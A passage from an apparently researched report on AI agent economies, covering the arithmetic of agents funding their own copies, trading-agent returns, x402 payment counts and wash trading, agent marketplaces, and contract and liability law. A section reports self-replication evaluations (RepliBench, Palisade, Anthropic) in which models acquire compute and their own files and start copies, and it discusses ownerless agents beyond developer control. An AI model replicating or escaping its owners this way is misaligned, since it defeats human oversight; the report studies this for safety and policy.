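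### When copies pay for more copies

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are only illustrative. An agent earns *r* a day and costs *c* a day to run. Starting a copy costs *S*. Each agent has a chance *d* of closing on any given day, perhaps because it loses its account or its clients, so it lasts 1/*d* days on average. If it spends its whole surplus on copies, the average number it starts in its lifetime is:

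(*r* − *c*) / (*S* × *d*)

Suppose an agent earns $8 a day, costs $5 a day to run, and has a 5% chance of failing each day. A copy costs $30. The agent has $3 left each day, so it can buy a copy every ten days. It lasts 20 days on average, long enough to start two copies. Each day the population gains about 10% from new copies and loses about 5% to failures, so it grows by about 5% a day and doubles in about two weeks.

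If *r* falls to $5.50, the surplus is 50 cents a day and an agent needs 60 days to pay for a copy. Most agents close before then. Agents average 0.33 copies each, so the population shrinks even though every agent earns more than it costs to run. To replace itself, an agent has to earn *c* + *S* × *d*, or $6.50 a day in this example.

Growth in the number of agents also reduces *r*, because the copies compete for the same customers. Suppose each agent can do up to $8 of work a day, and clients will spend up to $2,600 a day in total. Once there are more than 325 agents, they share the $2,600 equally.

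| Number of agents | Each earns per day | Copies each starts on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8.00 | 2.0 |
| 325 | $8.00 | 2.0 |
| 350 | $7.43 | 1.6 |
| 400 | $6.50 | 1.0 |
| 500 | $5.20 | 0.1 |

A single agent's descendants would reach 325 in about four months. After that there would not be enough work for all of them, and growth would stop at 400. If the agents also cut their prices, growth would stop sooner unless the lower prices brought in many new clients. Cheaper computing, the source of the replication feedback in RAND's model, would raise the limit. Halving both *c* and *S* would double it to 800 agents, but they would still share the same $2,600.

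The example is too generous because it treats *d* as fixed. An agent that spends everything on copies has no savings for a bad week. Seven days without clients would cost it $35, and it would probably have to close. Keeping a reserve makes closure less likely but slows down copying.

Dogariu and Pouwelse studied this trade-off by letting reserve size vary slightly between each server and its copies. Servers with small reserves multiplied faster when income was high, as expected. But servers with large reserves did not survive interruptions in income any better, so small reserves became more common in the fleet over time. The income was simulated, and longer interruptions might have reversed the result.

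### What replication tests measure

Safety researchers have mostly tested whether a model could copy itself against its developer's wishes. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute introduced *RepliBench*, which contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's own files, starting a copy and keeping it running. The five models in the first tests could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies.

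Scores have since risen quickly. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at getting money and computing power than at starting and maintaining copies.

UK AISI tested the steps separately, using simulated payment and cloud services where it could, so a 60% average does not mean that a model could replicate 60% of the time. A model that had to complete four stages in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, would succeed about 13% of the time. The institute also found no evidence of models trying to replicate unless someone had told them to.

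*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Euronews, May 2026) reported that Palisade Research had demonstrated AI models copying themselves to other computers in an experiment. But O'Reilly thought the results might look far less alarming on a well-monitored company network.

Anthropic published its own results in October. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed to self-replicate but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed. Anthropic expected small models to complete the sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. However, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the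 experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, where a business would run its agents.

These results matter for safety but have little bearing on the market. The bookkeeping agent rents access to its model, so it doesn't need to obtain the model's files, and its owner has already passed the identity check. A low score on *RepliBench* wouldn't prevent it from expanding in January. None of these tests requires a model to find a paying client, so a high score wouldn't help it much either.

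### Whether trading agents earn back their costs

Trading is a convenient test of self-funding because a trading agent needs no clients and its records include every gain and loss. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced TradeLens, a tool that uses these records to check whether an agent's decisions earn more than they cost.

An account can show a profit even when the agent's decisions earn less than its model costs. Suppose an agent turns $10,000 into $10,200 in a month, when holding the same shares would have produced $10,180. Its decisions added $20. If the agent spent $40 on its model, its owner would have been $20 better off without it. With $100,000 and the same percentage returns, the decisions would add $200 for the same $40, leaving the owner $160 better off.

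However, more capital helps only if the agent makes good decisions. Duan and colleagues found that the amount of capital, the frequency of trading and the design of the system mattered only because they increased or reduced the value of the agent's timing. An owner who responds to losses by giving the agent more money or letting it trade more often may therefore lose money faster. Models also failed in different ways, with DeepSeek-V3.2 choosing poor assets and GLM-4.7 buying and selling at the wrong times.

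Results from other trading agents are mostly discouraging. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of agents that their own laboratory ran. In the first, users funded 3,505 agents with real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and 16.2% of the agents finished with a profit. A 2.3% fee on every trade made it hard to profit. The second group traded mostly with imaginary money at live prices and lost money even before fees. In one week in August, 15% of its active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

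A more capable model may not solve the problem. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real situations from the second group with several frontier models and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a simple, narrow program that follows price trends and costs almost nothing to run made more money than any of the six language-model agents, though some of the agents beat a fund that tracks the US stock market.

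Short tests can also make an agent look better or worse than it is. The University of Hong Kong let several models trade currencies in live markets. Their results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, and models that traded more did not reliably earn more. With a range this wide, Qwen may just have been lucky.

Trading is probably harder than most ways of earning a living, because other traders quickly remove any easy profit, whereas a bookkeeper can get paid without outperforming every other bookkeeper. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) simulates something closer to ordinary business, with merchants competing for 24 customers. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most profit, at $2,976, but cost $890 to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and cost $186 to run, a difference equal to almost a quarter of Opus's profit. Across the models, profit depended more on the margin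 per sale than on the share of sales won, so an agent that wins clients by charging very little may still not cover its costs.

### Accounts from agents trying to support themselves

Some agents, or the people who run them, have published reports of their attempts to earn money. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, describes an agent with a budget of $30 a day that earned $50 from a single contract to build a bot, or 63 cents a day. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts without explanation, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. In the terms of the example above, *r* was far below *c*, and *d* was high because the agent depended on platforms that could remove it at any time.

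Conway Research offers software for agents that are supposed to pay for themselves or stop running. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, describes an agent that ran on the project's servers for more than 230 hours and paid for its own computing. This doesn't show that the agent earned the money, because someone else may have funded its wallet.

These reports are weak evidence because nobody has audited them and their writers chose to publish them. An agent that makes good money has a reason to keep its method private, and one that fails on the first day leaves nothing to write about. Some reports also promote a product. The post by samiopenlife asks readers to buy a $5 collection of essays, and describing a dramatic struggle for survival may sell more copies than reporting steady profits.

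These cases are also poor evidence of how specialized agents would do. samiopenlife wrote articles, bid for various jobs and built a website for other agents, so it never had a steady trade with regular clients. Claudius, the agent in Project Vend, did better running a single shop, but relied on people to restock the shelves.

Cryptocurrency projects have produced larger sums, though mostly from speculation. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, where an agent can have two "children" once the total value of its digital token reaches a threshold, then 500,000. An agent whose token falls too far in value "dies", and its remaining assets go to its parent. Reproduction therefore depends on what people will pay for an agent's token, and an agent can reproduce without any client finding it useful.

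*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label and examined ten investment projects closely. Tokens of such projects had reached a combined value of over $3 billion. According to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous*, most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded autonomously. Token holders lost a total of $191.7 million. A high token price is therefore poor evidence that a project's agent earns anything or even exists.

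### Copies an owner orders and copies nobody ordered

An agent market needs more agents when there is more work, but agents don't have to copy themselves independently of their owners. The bookkeeping agent's owner can let it start copies up to a limit, pay the bills from a company account and close the copies in February.

The two kinds of copying also stop at different points. In the example with $2,600 of work a day, each agent costs $6.50 a day, including the cost of replacing agents that close. An owner who wants the highest profit would stop at 325 agents and make $487.50 a day, because any further copies would only take work from the existing ones. Agents that spend every surplus on copies would continue to 400, leaving no profit.

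Qu and colleagues describe several arrangements between these extremes. All the copies might share one wallet, which would let the developer stop them by withdrawing the money. Each copy might have its own wallet and pay the developer a share of its surplus. Or each copy might keep everything it earns, leaving the developer with no control or profit. They expect the first two to appear before the third, because developers have a financial reason to choose them. This seems right, although they note that some people might release fully independent agents as an experiment.

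Independent copies would have one competitive advantage, which is that they don't need to make a profit for an owner. In the example, they could survive on $6.50 a day, a price at which an owner with the same costs would earn nothing. But an owner can reduce those costs by funding an agent through a bad week, replacing a closed account or dealing with an angry client. If this halved the daily chance of closing to 0.025, each agent would cost $5.75 a day, and the owner would make 75 cents a day per agent at the $6.50 price.

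## What agent payment systems and marketplaces show in use

Companies have already built systems that let the bookkeeping agent pay a stranger forty cents for a translation. Since May 2025, programs have made well over a hundred million small payments through one of these systems. The records are public, so researchers can try to work out how many of the payments were real purchases.

### Buying one translation

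The bookkeeping agent first has to find a translator. It could search Bazaar, a catalogue in which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lists services that accept automatic payment. If the translator is also an agent, the two can use Agent2Agent to agree on details such as which pages need translating and by when. If it is an ordinary program, the bookkeeping agent can use it as a tool through the Model Context Protocol, which provides a description of the input the program needs.

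Cards are poorly suited to payments as small as 40 cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the payment company Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments is 2.9% plus 30 cents. At that rate, the fee on a 40-cent payment would be about 31 cents, leaving the translator about 9 cents.

The payment protocol x402 avoids this fee. It is named after the web's code 402, "Payment Required", which, according to Visa, engineers set aside in 1997 for online payments that never became routine. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains how a payment works. The agent requests the translation, and the translator's server replies with code 402 and its terms. The agent then signs an authorisation for forty cents in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain,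 a shared public ledger, and pays the ledger's fee. Once the payment goes through, the server sends the translation.

The agent's owner can set limits in advance instead of approving each payment. In August 2026 the internet company Cloudflare introduced agent wallets with a spending limit and a list of permitted recipients, according to CNews' *Web3 Tech* (2026). The list protects the bookkeeping agent from fraud, but also stops it from hiring a translator its owner has never heard of.

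The translator gets paid before it delivers anything, and *A402* (2026) notes that facilitators do not check whether the seller has done the work. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes a standard, ERC-8183, that holds the buyer's money in escrow until an evaluator accepts or rejects the result. But an evaluator that can read Korean also costs money, possibly more than the translation.

Buyers also make mistakes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents that buy financial data through x402, gives two examples. An agent can pay twice for the same company filing and still value the company correctly, so its owner would notice only by checking the payments. It can also pay the right price but use figures from the wrong market, which the payments would not reveal.

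### Why the totals disagree

Tech Times reported that by late April 2026, about 69,000 active agents had made more than 165 million x402 payments worth roughly $50 million. A study that Visa commissioned from the data company Artemis found less than a third of that value for almost the same period, after removing tests and wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to look busy. wallstreet:online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reported a later count by the analysis company Chainalysis for Base, the Coinbase blockchain network that carries most x402 payments.

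| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Times | To late April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | All of x402 |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | All of x402, minus known tests and wash trading |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Base only |
| Chainalysis, in wallstreet:online | May 2025 to September 2026 | 138 million | Not stated | Base only |

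Ling and colleagues also counted 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million on a second network, Solana. That brings the total for the two networks to 186 million payments worth $53 million by June, so Tech Times' figures are plausible as raw totals.

The two counts for Base are harder to reconcile. Cryptopolitan (2026) reported 8.7 million payments in the week of 17 August, nearly all of them on Base. Adding that week alone to Ling and colleagues' June total gives about 145 million, more than Chainalysis counted by September. The two counts must be based on different definitions of an x402 payment.

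The measured volume of x402 payments depends heavily on the counting rule, because the ledger doesn't label them. Ling and colleagues applied several rules to the same 280 days. Counting every stablecoin transfer from any address that had ever relayed an x402 payment gave $42.3 billion, most of it unrelated to x402. Counting only transfers with the right kind of authorisation gave $772 million. Also requiring a known facilitator reduced this to $44.1 million, of which only $13.3 million went to services advertised in Coinbase's catalogue.

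Some published figures also seem out of date. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports 75 million payments worth $24 million for 30 days in July, but this is probably an old number that people kept repeating. It works out to 17.5 million payments a week, twice the number in the August week that Cryptopolitan called the busiest of the year. In March, *A402* had already reported $24 million as the total for x402's first seven months.

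Recent monthly values are much lower. In May, x402 handled $1.1 million in 30 days, according to Bitcoinist's *Coinbase's Base Unveils New Infrastructure For AI-Controlled Crypto Wallets*. Facilitators reported $1.24 million for the 30 days to 12 October, according to x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026). Although the amount of money changed little between May and October, the number of payments rose from under a million a week in March to 8.7 million in August, when the average payment was about four cents.

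### How much of it is real demand

To find out who was paying whom, Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where the sellers sent it. They then sorted the payments on Base into three groups.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: buyer and seller belong to the same group of linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
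| Unattributed: no visible link between buyer and seller | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. The operator lnpay gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and they made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address. About 98% of the money went straight back to the wallet that had supplied it.

The operators had an incentive to do this because public rankings order services by number of payments, and high traffic attracts buyers to some cryptocurrency tokens. It also cost them almost nothing, because facilitators paid the ledger's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate those fees at $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each. The largest sustained fall in traffic began on 1 January 2026, the day the biggest facilitator started charging for each payment. Some operators were winding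 down their wallets that month anyway, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

Some of the internal payments may be legitimate. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents would also fund them all from one account, and could look much like lnpay on the ledger. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for genuine trade, from $187,861 to $20.3 million over the 280 days. The lower figure counts payments from apparently unrelated buyers to services in the catalogue, and comes to about $670 a day for the whole of Base.

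Very few sellers could cover their costs from these payments. The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base pointed to only 811 different recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Among recipients that had received any payments, the median lifetime earnings were $3.96. That would not cover the first day's costs of an agent that takes $5 a day to run, as in the earlier example of copies paying for copies.

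October's figures are still small. x402intel could trace $32,900 in 30 days from 5,620 buyers to listed sellers on Base. It had validated 1,521 sellers, so the average was about $22 each. The true amount is higher, because x402intel left out every payment it could not match to a seller in the catalogue.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) reported in August that payments had passed their earlier peak even with wash trading excluded. Most of the growth was on Polygon, a network that Ling and colleagues did not study. Ling and colleagues also found that, among buyers from advertised services who were active for more than a week, 59% were still active after four weeks.

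Chainalysis found that owners are refilling their agents' wallets more often. Of the wallets that first received money in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more within 30 days. For the second quarter of 2026, the share was 89.3%, according to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. This suggests that owners have moved beyond one-off trials, but it doesn't prove that there are real customers, because an operator like lnpay could also top up its own wallets.

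New totals need the same checks. In November, the founder of the payment company t54 said that agents had made more than 10 million payments through its service on the XRP Ledger, according to COINTURK's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı*. Ling and colleagues had found that on Base, a different ledger, less than 1% of the payments from a group of wallets linked to t54 reached anyone outside the group. The newer payments may be different, but the total alone is not evidence that they are.

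Even a genuine purchase may not involve an AI agent. The ledger shows which wallet paid, but not whether a language model decided to buy or a simple script pays to look up the same share price every minute. One owner can also have hundreds of wallets. A count of "active agents" on x402 is therefore a poor guide to how many agents there are or how autonomously they work.

### Marketplaces where agents hire agents

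Agents can also hire each other for whole jobs. On the Virtuals network, one agent posts a job, agrees terms with another and puts the payment in escrow. An evaluator agent checks the result before the seller gets the money. RNWY's *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings* counted 3.23 million jobs by March 2026, requested by 27,441 addresses and supplied by 2,091.

This count includes every job that buyers had created, whether or not sellers finished it. BlockEden.xyz (2026), in an enthusiastic account of the network, reports 1.77 million completed jobs by the same month. If both counts are right, a little over half of the jobs were completed. Each buying address had created 118 jobs on average, so many buyers must be repeat customers. However, one seller accounted for 1.38 million of the jobs, and RNWY thinks it is probably a utility that many other agents use.

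Virtuals promotes a measure called "agentic GDP", which stood at $479 million in March. The agents' total revenue was $1.16 million, about 1/400 of that. The larger number probably includes money that agents move for their clients. An agent that charges $1 to exchange $1,000 of cryptocurrency would then add $1,000 to agentic GDP but only $1 to revenue. If all the revenue came from completed jobs, the average job brought in 66 cents.

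Virtuals also subsidises sellers. In February 2026 it began distributing up to $1 million a month among agents that sell services, giving more to those that complete more jobs, according to BlockEden.xyz. Two months at the full rate would exceed everything the agents had earned by March. The subsidy may attract useful sellers to a new market, but it also gives owners a reason to hire their own agents.

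The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a similar marketplace on 30 June 2026, after a trial with 50 providers. Its first sellers included CertiK, which checks whether a wallet or token is safe, and CoinAnk, which charges for market data by the request, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents*. Both sell narrow, clearly defined services, much like the converted invoices that a bookkeeping agent might buy. OKX's launch announcement described who could sell there, so it is not evidence that customers came back or that sellers made money.

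Registration counts can be especially misleading. RentAHuman.ai, where agents hire people for physical errands, attracted much attention in February 2026. Tech Times reported that researchers who watched the site for two weeks found about 83 visible active profiles. A $40 job to collect a package drew 30 applicants but went unfilled for days.

OKX's marketing chief thinks "agentic commerce" could become a trillion-dollar market within five years, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). OKX has an interest in this forecast because it wants to process the payments. x402's recent volume is about $15 million a year. Even if all of that volume were genuine, it would have to double roughly every four months to reach a trillion dollars in five years.

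### Instant Checkout and the new assistants

OpenAI had less success with ordinary shopping than it expected. Its Instant Checkout let people buy products inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI withdrew it in March 2026, five months after announcing it. The company said it did so because the feature was not flexible enough.

Tech Times gives more specific reasons. Only about 12 of the millions of merchants on Shopify, a platform for online shops, had started using it. OpenAI had not built a way to collect sales tax or keep stock information up to date across many shops. People were also happy to ask ChatGPT what to buy but did not want to pay there. Emily Pfeiffer, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, surveyed users that month and found that buying was the least common use of such tools, far behind asking questions and researching products.

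A more intelligent model would not have solved the tax or stock problems. These problems are more like that of Telescript's PersonaLink service, whose agents had too few places to visit.

*AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots had become popular by October. Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts this was "a bit of a turning point". A year earlier, he and others in the industry had expected agent commerce to depend on protocols that take some technical skill to use. Mastercard profits if agents shop more, and Lambert gave no sales figures, so his comment is weak evidence of how much people are buying through agents.

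But Mastercard has made it easier for agents to pay. Its Agent Pay service lets assistants buy from shops and pay government charges such as parking tickets. In June it added Agent Pay for Machines, which handles small, frequent payments from cards, bank accounts or stablecoins, according to CNews. Roberts explains that Mastercard built its tool on x402, which can carry instructions for any payment method the buyer and seller both accept, so the bookkeeping agent's owner might not need a cryptocurrency wallet.

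One Mastercard demonstration comes close to the bookkeeping story. The owner of a small snack company gives an agent $400 to run an advertising campaign, and the agent buys images, music, a script and social media space. It chooses and pays several suppliers without a person handling each purchase. But the demonstration is a promotional video, and buying stock music takes much less judgment than choosing a tax adviser.

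In many other products, a person still approves every payment. Base's tool for Claude and ChatGPT, released in May, lets the model propose a payment, which the user must confirm in a separate window, according to Bitcoinist. MIT economist Christian Catalini calls this "assisted checkout". The same month, Amazon's cloud business launched a service that lets agents find paid services and buy from them without approval each time.

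### Closed platforms and open networks

A company can keep agents inside its own platform or let them deal with anyone. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and its Buy for Me feature keep search, payment and delivery within Amazon, Tech Times reports. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers, is more open. It connects assistants to many shops, and each shop keeps its own checkout and customer records.

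Closed platforms have advantages for narrow agents. The platform can remove dishonest sellers, publish ratings and compensate customers when an agent makes a mistake. It can also require all sellers to describe their services in the same way, which would make it much easier for the bookkeeping agent to compare translators. Narrow agents need this help more than general ones do because they have little ability outside their trade.

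In return, the platform can charge high fees and sell the top places in its search results. The bookkeeping agent could not reach a cheaper translator on a rival platform, and a person's work and home assistants might be unable to coordinate. The platform's owner can also see which services sell well and offer them through its own general assistant.

On an open network, any agent could deal with any other, much as any browser can open any website. That would make it easier to switch suppliers, so platforms would have less power to charge high fees. But many companies would have to agree on common standards, and somebody would still have to check sellers and settle disputes.

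An assistant can avoid both models by clicking through ordinary websites as a person would. It can then reach almost any shop, but can only request what the website's forms allow. If a caterer's site has only a contact form, the assistant has to wait for a person to reply. Businesses that depend on advertising revenue also have a reason to block visitors that never look at the ads.

A few companies can control a market even when its payment protocol is open. Anyone can use x402, and its supporters now include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon's cloud business. But Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base and another handled 68% on Solana. Amazon could also adopt a shared payment protocol and still decide which sellers its customers see.

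### Who is trading with whom

If specialised agents were trading with each other, many would both buy and sell. A translation agent might spend part of its forty-cent fee on a legal dictionary, and the dictionary's agent might buy storage. Ling and colleagues found almost none of this on x402. Money flowed from buyers to a few large recipients and rarely went further, and the 40 largest recipients had hardly any buyers in common. The payments could still be genuine, since a company that charges for each use of its data would produce the same pattern, but this looks more like customers paying for a service than agents trading with each other.

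The timing of the payments also suggests that people start much of the genuine work during their day, and their agents buy what they need for it. Regular buyers from advertised services were much more active at some hours than others, while the linked wallets paid at a nearly constant rate day and night. According to Chainalysis, agents' purchases for genuine work are mostly data, code checks and answers from AI models.

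Virtuals has more two-way trade. RNWY's counts of buyers and sellers add up to about 800 more than its total of 28,724 addresses, so about 800 addresses must have both bought and sold. That is well over a third of all sellers. Some may belong to owners testing their own agents or trying to collect the subsidy, but this is the closest any of these systems has come to a market of agents that hire one another. Virtuals agents had together earned about $1.2 million by March.

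The sellers in these markets are often narrow, but many are closer to tools than to agents. A price feed, for example, answers requests but does not pursue a goal over several steps. The buyers are probably more general. OKX's marketplace works with general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and Base's payment tool works with Claude and ChatGPT. For now, the usual arrangement seems to be that a general model buys from narrow software and makes the harder decisions itself.

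Trade between agents is therefore a small part of what companies call agent commerce, probably a few million dollars at most so far. Nobody can measure the exact share, because assistants' card purchases look much like any other online shopping. But it would not take many assistants to outspend agents that trade with each other. If 83 businesses each had an assistant spend a $400 advertising budget, the total would exceed all the purchases that x402intel could trace to listed sellers on Base in a month.

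## What contract, identity and liability rules require

Suppose the bookkeeping agent buys a forty-cent translation that turns out to be wrong. The client, a café, leases an espresso machine from a Korean supplier, and the translation agent translates the lease as a sale contract. The bookkeeping agent then deducts the full price of the machine from the café's profits. A year later the tax office charges the café $900 in penalties and interest, and the café wants its money back.

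Better agents would make such mistakes rarer, but somebody still has to pay for the ones that remain.

### Whose contract it is

The café hired the bookkeeping company, so it can make a claim against the company, which can't blame its software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

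The company's own claim against the translator's owner depends on a contract that no person ever saw. Such a contract can be valid under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Massachusetts's version of the rule, *Section 14*, provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

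The model law's drafters reasoned that a program is a tool and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. A contract requires intention, which comes from the people who program and use the software. If a company's computer orders parts whenever stocks run low, the company has placed the order, just as if an employee had signed it.

The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that software might one day learn and rewrite its own instructions, so they left courts room to adapt the definition. For now, the rule attributes a contract to the person or company using the agent, whether the agent is narrow or general.

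Singapore also recognises contracts between programs, and its courts have decided whose knowledge matters when such a contract involves a mistake. In 2017, because of a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. A party can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake, but programs don't know anything in the relevant sense. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. It found that the programmer had not known of a mistake and held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades.

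This approach works well for a narrow program whose rules somebody wrote. The court was considering deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. If an agent runs on a language model, its developer may have had no idea what price it would ask, so examining the developer's knowledge may not help a court much.

### Who pays for the mistake

Even with a valid contract, the bookkeeping company could owe the café $900 and recover only the forty-cent fee from the translator. The translator's terms may limit its liability to that fee. Without such a term, courts generally award only losses that the seller could have foreseen, and the translator might not be able to tell from a forty-cent order that a tax return depends on it.

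If one translation in 5,000 causes a loss of this size, the expected loss is 18 cents per translation, so a 40-cent translation really costs 58 cents. A more careful translator that charges 50 cents and makes such a mistake once in 20,000 jobs would really cost 54.5 cents. A company that has to compensate its clients would choose the careful translator. A company whose contracts leave the loss with its clients would save ten cents per translation by choosing the cheaper one.

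Recovering the forty cents can also be difficult. US consumers can dispute a credit card charge if the seller doesn't deliver what it agreed to, and they are protected against payments they didn't authorise. But someone who gives an agent permission to shop has usually authorised its foolish purchases too. If the agent that bought a duplicate snowboard in Project Deal had bought it from a shop, a refund would probably have depended on the shop's returns policy.

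The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act protects a person who makes an error when dealing with a program, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100. The person can cancel the order if the program gave them no chance to correct it and they promptly report the error, return what they received and have not benefited from what they received. This rule doesn't cover an error by the buyer's own agent, which falls under the ordinary law of mistake. A buyer may therefore have better protection when they type the wrong number themselves than when their agent makes the same error.

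Consumers in the European Union can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, which helps when an agent has chosen badly, but the bookkeeping company isn't a consumer. If it paid in stablecoins, it also can't ask a card company to reverse the payment, so the translator has to agree to return the money. Escrow would help only if someone notices the mistake before releasing the payment, and here the penalty arrived a year later. For services this cheap, refunds will mostly come from sellers who want to keep their customers.

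### An agent with no owner

If another company owns the translator, the bookkeeping company at least has someone to complain to. An AI agent ordinarily can't own property, be sued or make a contract on its own behalf, because the law reserves these capacities for people and organisations such as companies. An agent can control money by holding the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, but this doesn't make it the legal owner. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

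An owner who stops supervising an agent is still responsible for its contracts. Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer has released the agent, no longer controls it and takes no share of its earnings. If that agent mistranslates the lease, the bookkeeping company could try to sue the developer, but might have to show that releasing the agent was careless. A court might order the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the agent's wallet, but this would recover little if the agent spends every surplus on new copies.

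The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has suggested that people could get around this by setting up a limited liability company whose rules require it to do whatever an agent decides, then leaving the company. The company could own the agent's money, and customers could sue it. However, many US states dissolve such a company once it has had no members for 90 days, so someone usually has to remain a member.

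An agent without an owner can charge less because it doesn't need a profit, but customers who have nobody to sue may insist on an even lower price, or refuse to pay until they have checked the work. Such an agent would be limited mostly to cheap jobs whose results are easy to check, while agents with owners can take on work where a mistake costs much more than the fee.

### Tying an agent to its principal

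Online services often check new customers' identities in ways that only work for people. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an imaginary entrepreneur, Sam, who wants to sell a sales dashboard. To register a web address, Sam has to create an account, enter contact details and a card number, and type in a code sent by phone. Sam then has to open more accounts for servers and other services. Even services designed for programs require a person to sign up first.

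These checks are a small burden for the bookkeeping company, because a person can open the accounts once and the copy the agent starts in January can use them too. An agent with no owner would face the same checks but have no person to pass them.

The translator needs to know whether the agent that contacts it really acts for the bookkeeping company. A digital credential can show this. A bank or other trusted organisation checks the company's identity and signs a statement linking the company to a cryptographic key. The company uses that key to sign a second statement, which might authorise the agent to spend up to $5 per purchase until 31 January. The agent shows both statements and signs a new message with its own key, which proves that it didn't copy somebody else's credential. The translator checks the signatures and makes sure that nobody has withdrawn either statement.

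Telescript's agents carried similar information in the 1990s. If each copy has its own key, the owner can cancel one copy's authority without stopping the others. The translator also learns whom to pursue if the agent breaks its promises. But this credential doesn't show whether an agent does good work, so buyers also need a record of its past jobs.

### ERC-8004

Developers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004, a standard for such records, in August 2025. It uses three public registers on Ethereum or a compatible network:

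- The identity register gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent's services and how to contact it.
- The reputation register holds ratings from clients.
- The validation register records the results when an agent asks an independent checker to examine its work.

The bookkeeping agent could look up the translator's number before hiring it, read its ratings and see whether a checker had approved any of its Korean translations. After the tax penalty, it could post a bad rating for other buyers to see. It could not use ERC-8004 to get its money back, because the standard leaves payments to other systems.

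The standard also doesn't require an owner to give a legal name. An owner can choose to prove control of a web address, which may help a buyer identify the company. The bookkeeping company could therefore learn a lot about the translator's past work and still not know whom to sue.

Owners can manipulate ratings. ERC-8004 stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a second wallet and post ratings from it. The standard's summary function requires a reader to choose which reviewers to count, because totals that include everyone are easy to inflate. An owner can also sell an agent's identity, so a dishonest buyer could acquire a good record without earning it. A good record also does not guarantee that the agent still runs on the same model, since the owner can switch to a cheaper one.

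### How cheap copies weaken reputation

Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a robust reputation system can make good standing worth more than the immediate gain from deceiving someone. This works only if a dishonest seller loses something when its reputation collapses, but an agent's owner can escape a bad reputation in seconds by starting a copy under a new name.

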